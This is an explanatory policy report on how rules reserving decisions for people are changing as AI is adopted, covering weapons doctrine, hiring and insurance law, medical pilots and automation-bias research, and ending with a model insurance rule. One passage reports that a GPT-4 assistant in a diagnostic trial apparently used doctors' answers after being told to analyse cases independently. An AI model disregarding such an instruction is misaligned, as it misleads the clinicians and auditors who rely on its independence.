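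Some errors are also much easier to catch than others. A clerk can confirm in minutes that a case exists and contains the quoted words, but to find out whether the draft overlooked a more relevant case, she has to redo much of the research. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. In Texas, Judge Xavier Rodriguez encourages his staff to use AI but makes them check everything it writes against a legal database, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025). He tested AI on a 130-page ruling he had already written, and estimates that it could have cut the work from ten months to two, including the checks.

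## How do these rules change over time?

A rule that reserves a decision for people can weaken in four ways. Lawmakers can amend its text. An authority can grant exceptions or run pilots that later become normal practice. Officials can redefine the decision so that the rule covers less of it, and staff can change how they work even though the text stays the same.

Some of these changes are justified. If an agency kept a decision from AI only to prevent mistakes, and new tests on similar cases show that AI now makes fewer than people do, the agency should revise the rule. Without such tests, it is only guessing that the software is good enough.

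### Amended laws

Since 2025, lawmakers in Britain, the EU and Colorado have relaxed or postponed limits on automated decisions, or proposed to do so:

| Law | Earlier rule | Change | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection law | Prohibited most solely automated decisions with serious effects | Permits most of them, with safeguards | Economic growth |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Allows automation if "necessary" for a contract | Proposal to read "necessary" more loosely | Clearer, simpler rules |
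| EU AI Act | Oversight duties in hiring from August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 | Technical standards weren't ready |
| Colorado's 2024 AI law | Appeal to a person, where feasible, from February 2026 | Postponed to June 30, 2026 | Cost and complexity |

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made the biggest change. Employers may now let software reject applicants as long as they tell the applicants and let them comment, contest the decision and get a person to intervene. Most of these safeguards help only applicants who complain, while the old law also protected those who didn't.

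The act is stricter in one respect. It counts a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so a manager merely clicking to approve it isn't enough to avoid the safeguards. But ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could loosen the definition without a new act.

The government promoted the act mainly by saying it would boost the economy, not by citing tests that show hiring or lending software makes fewer mistakes than people. To some extent, the act also brought the law into line with existing practice, since many of the employers the ICO studied were probably already making solely automated decisions.

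Under the EU proposal, which the European Commission published in November 2025, automation could count as "necessary" in the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. An employer could then rely on the exception instead of hiring more recruiters.

The delay to the AI Act is easier to defend because, without finished standards, employers and developers would have had to guess what some of their duties meant. But it also means that software will screen applicants for another sixteen months without the act's oversight rules. Colorado legislators postponed their law in a special session in August 2025, partly to give themselves time to rewrite it. Neither delay followed new evidence about how well AI makes the decisions these laws cover.

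### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a review of the directive every year. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the aim is to keep the directive current as AI's capabilities rapidly evolve.

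An annual review is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, and it could make the rules stricter or looser. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The memorandum's own reasons, however, have little to do with performance, and it cites no data on how often weapons or their operators make mistakes. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and warns that rivals are developing autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

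The order of the deadlines also suggests that evidence wasn't the priority. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive on autonomous weapons, but gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

The 90 days ended on September 3. No revised directive appears to be public as of early December, so nobody outside the government can say what has changed. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has pressed ahead with the weapons. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes plans for a new command that would combine the military's scattered drone programs, with a first operational capability by October 2027. The memo's signatories wrote that if Congress doesn't pass the legislation the command needs, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

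The memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That describes a human on the loop. The memorandum does not tell the Pentagon to remove people from decisions, but it omits the existing directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what was going into the rewrite. He told NOTUS that taking people out of these decisions makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who led the previous update, is less worried because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would still like Congress to put the human role into law. His confidence is reasonable for weapons that might hit American troops, but a commander has a weaker incentive to demand reliability when the likely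 victims are foreign civilians.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the department's directive on autonomous weapons a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the directive has never required that. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which CSIS wrote before the 2023 revision, corrected an army colonel who had made the same claim. The mistake makes the current rule sound stricter than it is, so the public could easily misjudge how much a new version changes.

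NSPM-11 may also have removed a written limit on AI's role in nuclear decisions. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum on AI and a framework of prohibited uses. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts that the White House prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions. That wording comes from the framework. NSPM-11 rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance" and contains no nuclear limit of its own.

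Read literally, this ends the prohibition, although DiNapoli's article, published a month later, still presents it as current policy. The promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was made separately, and the replacement guidance or a planned classified annex could restore the limit. There is no sign that the administration wants to automate nuclear launches, but a single sentence about something else seems to have removed part of the written basis for the clearest rule of its kind.

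### Exceptions and pilots

An exception can be the best way to get evidence, because it lets an authority try AI on a few cases before changing the general rule. In January 2026, Utah announced that it would let software from Doctronic, a health technology company, renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The pilot is part of a state program that suspends certain rules for companies testing AI. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones such as opioids.

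Doctronic supplied evidence beforehand that its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That is impressive, but urgent care differs from renewing a prescription, where the main danger is missing a reason to stop the drug. The figure also measures agreement with doctors, who may have been wrong.

As a safeguard, Utah's pilot has doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software works alone. If they find no serious errors in those 250, the true rate is probably below about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would rule out a very bad system but still allow up to about 12,000 serious errors per million renewals, so Utah will need to keep checking long after the first 250.

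In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, a private organization that resolves disputes outside court, made a narrower exception by introducing an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Its developers built it using more than 1,500 past construction awards. If both parties agree to use the system, it evaluates the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it.

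Because a human reviews the AI arbitrator's work, this is a final-decision rule, with the weaknesses such rules often have. The parties' consent addresses a different concern, the loss of a human hearing. Two companies may reasonably give up a human hearing to settle a bill quickly, while a criminal defendant facing prison can't do so as freely. But consent means less if a large builder puts the AI arbitrator into its standard contract and small subcontractors have to sign. The association planned to extend the system to other kinds of dispute in 2026. Comparing the AI's decisions with past awards can show whether it decides as human arbitrators have, but not whether those arbitrators were right.

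A pilot can also become permanent before anyone has established what it showed. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary decided to make the targeting project Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. Every American regional command already used it. The news came three weeks after the strike on the school in Minab, when there was still no public finding about Maven's part in it.

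A congressional measure that AGORA summarizes requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver from Directive 3000.09. Each notice must give the reason, the weapon and how long the waiver will last. Legislators could then at least notice if the Pentagon kept renewing a temporary waiver.

### Redefining the human role

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, its guidance to commanders on how to choose and strike targets, without announcing the change. Bloomberg reported it in June after seeing internal documents, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

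The full text of the Pentagon doctrine remains secret, but Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (2026) reports that it refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" as a step beyond today's systems, which keep a human in the loop. He concludes that the doctrine has already moved people from starting strikes to watching them, which probably goes too far. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) relays press reports that the doctrine describes a *possible* transition and states that humans initiate actions under current rules. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making American policy look reckless, so its milder account is more believable than usual.

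If a rule changes from requiring a person's approval to only requiring that she monitor, the biggest change is in what happens when she does nothing. Suppose software proposes 200 strikes and the officer on duty is too busy to look at 40 of them, including two that are mistaken. Those 40 wait if each strike needs her approval, but all of them go ahead if she only monitors.

The doctrine acknowledges some of the danger. Wondrasek quotes its warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and reports that it includes new material on reducing civilian harm. Sputnik quotes a spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that the revision followed a comprehensive, multi-year study and drew on lessons from different situations. That study may have included good evidence about AI, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. The reasons reported in the press are the speed of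 future wars and rivals' progress with AI. These are reasons to want faster strikes, but they aren't evidence that faster strikes would hit the right targets.

A weapon's category can also change through policy alone. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous purely as a matter of policy, although they are capable of acting autonomously. An operator selects the target because her orders require it. A commander could remove her from the decision by changing those orders, and an inspector would find no new hardware.

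Redefining a term can also make rules stricter. CSIS argues that software for combining sensor data and selecting targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon accepted the proposal, Maven might need senior review, which it does not need now.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Companies that sell AI can also reserve decisions for people by writing limits into their contracts. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that barred using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to seek contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to give up the two limits.

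The company's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about performance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for national defense and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. This objection would therefore weaken as models improved, unlike his objection to mass surveillance, which concerned civil liberties.

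The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use and that the law already restricted it. It objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do. An officer can't easily plan an operation that a supplier may later decide breaks its terms of service, and voters didn't choose Anthropic's executives. But existing law is less restrictive than the Pentagon suggested. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in targeting.

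On February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation normally meant for threats from foreign adversaries. The United States attacked Iran the next day. NOTUS reported that Claude helped organize 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours, so the military was apparently still relying on the model while its leaders were calling Anthropic a risk.

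Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies while the cases continued. Neither court decided whether a supplier may insist on such limits.

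NSPM-11, a June memorandum, requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but the first requirement closely fits the dispute.

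Other suppliers accepted softer limits. Google agreed in April to supply AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report cited in an analysis from Fudan University. Google's contract still includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision. The analysis adds that buying from several companies weakens any one company's ability to enforce its own policies, because the Pentagon can switch to another if one refuses.

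Neither side published tests of how well a current model chooses targets. Amodei's claim about reliability was plausible in February and may still be. The Pentagon responded by disputing who had the right to decide, rather than by offering evidence that the models were good enough.

### Practice under an unchanged rule

Users often hand over more to AI as they gain experience, even when the rules stay the same. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Users can approve each action or let the tool act without asking. New users let it approve all of its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%.

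Experienced users also interrupted the tool more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That could be a better use of their attention, especially since Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of the tool's permission requests. But the data don't show whether the interruptions caught the serious mistakes. The most experienced users are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so experience may not explain all of the difference.

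People may also lose the skill that justified giving them the decision. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 procedures each. The researchers measured how often they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer:

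| Procedures | Patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors who had become used to the AI found fewer adenomas when they worked without it. The study wasn't randomized, so other causes are possible. The patients may have differed, and the doctors may have been more tired, because the centers did about 74% more procedures in the later three months. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures.

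Even so, the figures show how drift could create the evidence used to justify it. A hospital that tested AI only after introducing it would find that doctors' detection rate was 2.9 percentage points higher with it than without it. But their rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than it had been before the AI arrived. If the decline was real, a regulator who relaxed a rule because of the first comparison would be treating the damage as evidence for the change. The useful baseline is how well people performed before they came to depend on the software.

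In the military, far fewer people are now behind each decision. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that 20 people can now do targeting work that used to take 2,000. Its *Beyond Targeting* also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, has said humans will always make the final decisions. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of operations.

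Together these figures give a sense of scale, although they describe different teams. If 20 people working 12-hour shifts shared 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes of staff time for each, while 2,000 people would have 24 hours. Cooper's promise could hold in both cases, but a person can find out much less in 14 minutes. Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that witnesses made a similar point to Congress in September, warning that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene.

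The offices meant to notice such problems are also short of staff. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) reports that a GAO audit found the Pentagon's AI oversight office was 70% understaffed. Nearly half of its plan for responsible AI was unfinished, and its main coordinating council had not met for months.

Necessity can change practice faster than policy does. Russian jamming cuts the radio links between Ukrainian drones and their pilots, so some drones finish their attacks on their own, according to Wondrasek. He also relays a report that in 2024 a small swarm near Chasiv Yar chose and struck targets without human input. Ukraine denies using such weapons, and nobody has confirmed the report. An army under attack has reason to accept more errors than it would in peacetime, but soldiers tend to keep methods that worked,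 so these methods may outlast the war.

### Rules that became stricter

Many rules became stricter in the same period. Courts in Gujarat and Quebec restricted judges' use of AI, several American states required clinicians to make insurance refusals, and the EU's platform directive required people to decide suspensions and dismissals.

Evidence preceded some of these changes, but it rarely supported the specific rule that followed. The best-documented failure before the insurance laws, at Cigna, was good evidence that refusals needed more care. But Cigna already had doctors signing every refusal, so the case gave little reason to think that requiring a doctor would provide that care. Courts could point to many invented citations, which justify checking an AI's research but have little bearing on whether it could weigh a settled point of law.

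The Food and Drug Administration has come closest to revising its limits based on evidence, authorizing IDx-DR only after a trial. The same approach would also work for tightening limits if later data showed that a product had become less reliable.

Senator Mark Kelly's addition to the Senate defense bill would write the 2023 directive into law, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It is the most important attempt in the United States to tighten military rules, and it responds directly to the order to rewrite them. A professor quoted in the journal attributes the effort to fears that an autonomous weapon will kill civilians when no human clearly made the decision. But the law would also preserve the directive's gaps, such as its omission of targeting software at headquarters, and Congress corrects its mistakes more slowly than the Pentagon does.

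International rules have made less progress. In September 2026, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported that draft United Nations rules on autonomous weapons no longer required a person to check each target before a strike. It attributed the weaker text to the United States and Russia. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) said the United States was likely to oppose negotiations on a binding treaty when countries met in Geneva on November 16 to consider the next steps. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favor of such a treaty. The dozen or so opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, which are among the countries most likely to use these weapons.

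## What would make such rules better aimed and more durable?

Governments and companies have mostly changed these rules without first measuring how well people and software make the decisions in question. Several proposals would require such measurements, either before an organization adopts a tool or while its staff use it. Others would specify in the rule what evidence should prompt a change.

### Proof before adoption

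Green, who found little evidence that human oversight works, would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to explain in writing why it should use one at all and show by experiment that its staff can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green's proposal is modeled partly on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

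Some uses would fail immediately because they cross a "red line". Green gives the examples of predictive policing and police facial recognition, which critics consider unjust however accurate they become. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
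|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, perhaps with some supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if tests show a benefit |

This is better aimed than a scale based mainly on stakes because it accounts for the tool's measured accuracy. The discretion column has held up less well because Green assumed in 2022 that algorithms follow fixed rules and can't adapt to unusual cases.

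Green would begin the experiments with laypeople, because they are cheap to recruit, and then move on to professionals. An agency that tested only laypeople might reject a tool that its own staff could oversee. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, while studies of experts doing familiar work found weaker bias or none. But experts can also be misled, as many of the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were when they followed wrong advice. The agency therefore needs to test the people who will do the job, preferably on real files and with a normal workload.

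The EDPS also favors public evaluation and approval before deployment, and wants standard measures of how well oversight works. But suppliers now replace their models every few months, often faster than a public body can hold a consultation. Instead of approving each version, the body could approve a test and a pass mark that every new version must meet.

### A judgment before the answer

Having reviewers study a case and record their own answer before they see the software's may reduce automation bias. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they interrupt the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that these measures can reduce overreliance on AI, but later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence in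 psychiatric cases. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) compared the two orders directly in *From Tool to Teammate*. They gave 70 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who first worked alone earned 75% of the available points, and 82% after consulting the AI. Doctors who had the AI from the start earned 85%. That three-point difference could be due to chance, but the second group did about nine points better on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that matter most to a patient. The AI's own answers scored slightly higher than either group's. When the AI is that good, asking doctors to commit to an answer first may reduce accuracy somewhat, perhaps because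 they hold on to their own mistakes.

A recorded first answer is still useful as evidence, because an auditor can count how often wrong AI advice overturned a right answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes this measure of automation bias from an earlier review. Judging cases unaided also keeps reviewers in practice. Patients seem to prefer that doctors judge first, too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read invented medical cases were averse to diagnostic AI, but not when the doctor had formed her own view before seeing its output.

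The software shouldn't receive the reviewer's answer either. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyze each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that it used her answers anyway. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports the same problem in its title. If the AI adapts its answer to the doctor's, their agreement is much weaker evidence that she is right.

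### Who finds the case and who decides it

A rule can also let software find cases but require a person to decide them. For example, software might flag that a patient's file contains no record of physical therapy, and a clinician would then decide whether that is a reason to refuse surgery.

Good experimental evidence supports this. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. They sent the police more often to African-American and Muslim men when a biased system recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed unbiased when the same system only attached a descriptive flag to the case.

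Withholding advice can have drawbacks, though. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that hid its inaccurate predictions from clinicians and told them that the model "defers to you". This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, where clinicians missed a problem.

The person who decides should also be independent of whoever gains from the result. The EDPS describes experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A second reviewer from the same company may add little protection. If an organization does use two reviewers, the EDPS notes that they can work in parallel, without knowing each other's answers, so that neither influences the other.

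### Planted errors and published figures

Airports have long tested whether baggage screeners are still paying attention. Their systems project pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags and notify the screener afterward that the threat was fictitious. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this and that airports also use it to identify weak screeners.

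Planted items can improve performance as well as measure it. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, adding planted letters raised the share of real ones they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. But in another, students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. An insurer that planted only obvious mistakes would therefore train its reviewers to find obvious mistakes. The letter search was much simpler than reading a medical file, so the benefit may not be the same size there.

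An organization can plant errors to measure the share of mistakes its reviewers miss, which is otherwise very hard to find out. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers disclose a similar figure for flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their staff. A reliable figure requires a fair number of tests. If a reviewer catches 80 of 100 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%.

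Override rates are easier to collect. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing. Suppose software is wrong in 4% of the refusals it proposes and a clinician catches half of those errors. She would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of approving 500 refusals in a row, so a clinician who does that almost certainly isn't catching half the errors. A high rate of agreement is hard to interpret without a measured error rate. For example, the EDPS mentions an audit of a Spanish tool for assessing domestic violence, which found that police followed it in 95% of cases.

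The effort required to override an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. This is evidence against requiring a written reason for overriding an AI but not for accepting its suggestion.

### Opening and closing a decision

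A rule can state in advance how well an AI must perform before it is given a decision, and what failure would take that decision away again. Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions comes close. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term. It requires Doctronic to report every month how often its software and its doctors agree, and to report benchmark results for three phases of review. If the company breaks its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement ends. Either side can also end it at any time.

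The pilot's early results show why a test should use the same kind of case as the real work. Before the launch, the company reported that its software agreed with doctors 99.2% of the time on urgent care. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of renewals, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew. The two figures measure different things, but 9% is a lot of disagreement for a supposedly routine task. The company has since claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events.

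Evidence has also accumulated slowly. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), citing state data, reports 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Because the first stage requires checking 250 requests in each group of drugs, at most nine groups could have passed it in those nine months. That pace is reasonable for a cautious test, but a rule with a fixed date for the next stage would have forced a decision without the evidence.

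Who sets the test matters as much as the score needed to pass it. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot. Utah's medical licensing board found out about the pilot through news reports, according to its head, and 11 of its members asked the state in March to halt it. Doctors have a financial interest in keeping prescriptions to themselves, and the company has one in taking them over, so neither should set the standard alone. The state has begun an independent review.

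Someone also has to keep checking the results after a decision is opened to AI. The practical way is to review a sample of cases, but the EDPS warns that sampling finds harm only after it has happened and can miss errors that affect a small group. Auditors can reduce the risk of missing those errors by sampling more heavily from such groups.

### A redrafted rule on insurance refusals

California's 2024 law is a good basis for a better rule because it already lets only a competent clinician issue refusals and requires the clinician to consider the patient's history. The version below adds the best-supported measures. Its numbers are illustrative, and a legislature should test them before writing them into law.

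1. A refusal is any decision to deny, delay, reduce or replace care that a doctor has requested, whether on medical grounds or because of missing paperwork. A request that the insurer hasn't decided by the legal deadline counts as approved.
2. Software may approve requests. It may also point out facts in the patient's record and show where they appear. It may not refuse a request, recommend a refusal or score the case.
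3. Before seeing anything the software has produced about a case, a licensed clinician competent in the field must read the doctor's request and the relevant records. She must then record a provisional decision and her main reason.
4. If she first decides to approve and later wants to refuse, a second clinician who doesn't know her view must independently reach the same refusal.
5. Insurers may not give reviewers quotas or tie their pay to speed or refusals. Approving a request may not take more steps than refusing it.
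6. The regulator adds test cases to each reviewer's queue, at a rate of at least one in fifty. They come from closed files in which an independent panel found the care necessary, and some carry misleading flags. No patient's care depends on the answer.
7. Every quarter, the insurer publishes its median review time, how often clinicians changed their first decision, how many test cases they wrongly refused and how many refusals patients overturned on appeal.
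8. The regulator may let software refuse one type of request alone if published criteria already settle when that treatment is worth paying for. The software must first wrongly refuse fewer requests than unaided clinicians do, by a margin too large to be chance. The test must cover at least 2,000 recent requests that an independent panel considers necessary, and the insurer must register it in advance.
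9. This permission covers one version of the software for 12 months. It ends at once if an audit finds more wrong refusals than the clinicians made in the original test, or if the insurer fails to publish its figures. Patients can always appeal to a clinician outside the insurer.
10. The legislature reviews the rule after three years. If it takes no action, clauses 8 and 9 lapse and the rest stay in force.

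Clause 4 makes it harder for software to change an approval to a refusal than a refusal to an approval. That suits insurance, where the insurer already has a reason to look for wrong approvals. The same clause would be hard to justify in a field where wrong approvals and wrong refusals do similar harm.

The test cases in clause 6 also guard against automatic refusals. If software approves every request it finds acceptable, a clinician soon learns that she sees only the ones it wouldn't approve, and she may treat this as a recommendation to refuse. If she knows that an independent panel has found some of the requests in her queue necessary, she has a reason to read each one. One test case in fifty may not be enough, but the regulator could raise the rate if reviewers kept failing the tests.

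The number in clause 8 comes from a calculation. Suppose unaided clinicians wrongly refuse 6% of the requests and the software 4%, and their mistakes are unrelated. With 2,000 requests, the difference of two percentage points has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so it is probably real. With 500 requests, the margin would be 2.7 points, and the software would fail the test even though it was better. Software could also pass by approving everything, but it would then refuse nobody, so the insurer would have no use for the permission.

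Clause 10 avoids a weakness of ordinary expiry dates. If the whole rule lapsed, insurers would gain whenever the legislature was too busy or divided to renew it.

### Cost, delay and gaming

The rule would be expensive. If a careful review takes ten minutes and a clinician's time costs $150 an hour, each refusal costs $25. At that rate, reviewing the 300,000 claims that Cigna refused in two months would have cost $7.5 million. An insurer would probably pay many small claims it now refuses, and some of that cost would reach customers through higher premiums. The expense seems reasonable for claims with a serious chance of being valid, but poor value where the refusals are nearly always right. Clause 8 lets insurers show which refusals those are.

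Delay is a smaller problem, because software could still approve requests immediately. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who judged first took about a minute longer on cases that lasted around 11 minutes, and the difference could have been chance. The deadline in clause 1 also stops an insurer from saving money by leaving requests in a queue, which patients in Medicare's pilot had reason to fear. However, the deadline could lead an understaffed insurer to rush its refusals.

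Insurers and reviewers could game every published figure. A clinician can leave a file open without reading it, or change a few decisions at random to look independent. Test cases are harder to game because the regulator knows the right answer, but reviewers may learn to recognize them, as screeners may with the unrealistic images that some airport systems produce. An insurer could also keep retaking the test in clause 8 until it passed by chance. Software no better than the clinicians has about a 2.5% chance of passing on one attempt, but about a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten. Registration lets the regulator count the failures and demand stronger evidence after each one.

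### Decisions that no test should open

Some people would reject clause 8 no matter how good the test was. The sponsor of Washington's law appealed to the physician's oath, an argument that doesn't depend on the error rate. Green worries that better oversight makes it harder to object to a tool that is unjust even when it works. The EDPS would reject some systems outright, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, rather than rely on a person to correct them.

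A legislature that agrees with the sponsor should delete clauses 8 and 9 and explain why, so that later legislatures don't mistake the rule for a temporary precaution against bad software. It should also give the patient a chance to speak to the clinician who decides. The other clauses would still be worth having, because a clinician who only signs the software's decision doesn't give the patient the human decision they are owed. Similarly, a court that reserves prison sentences for judges because they are value judgments doesn't need to set a pass mark for software, though it still has good reason to check that its judges are making the choice.
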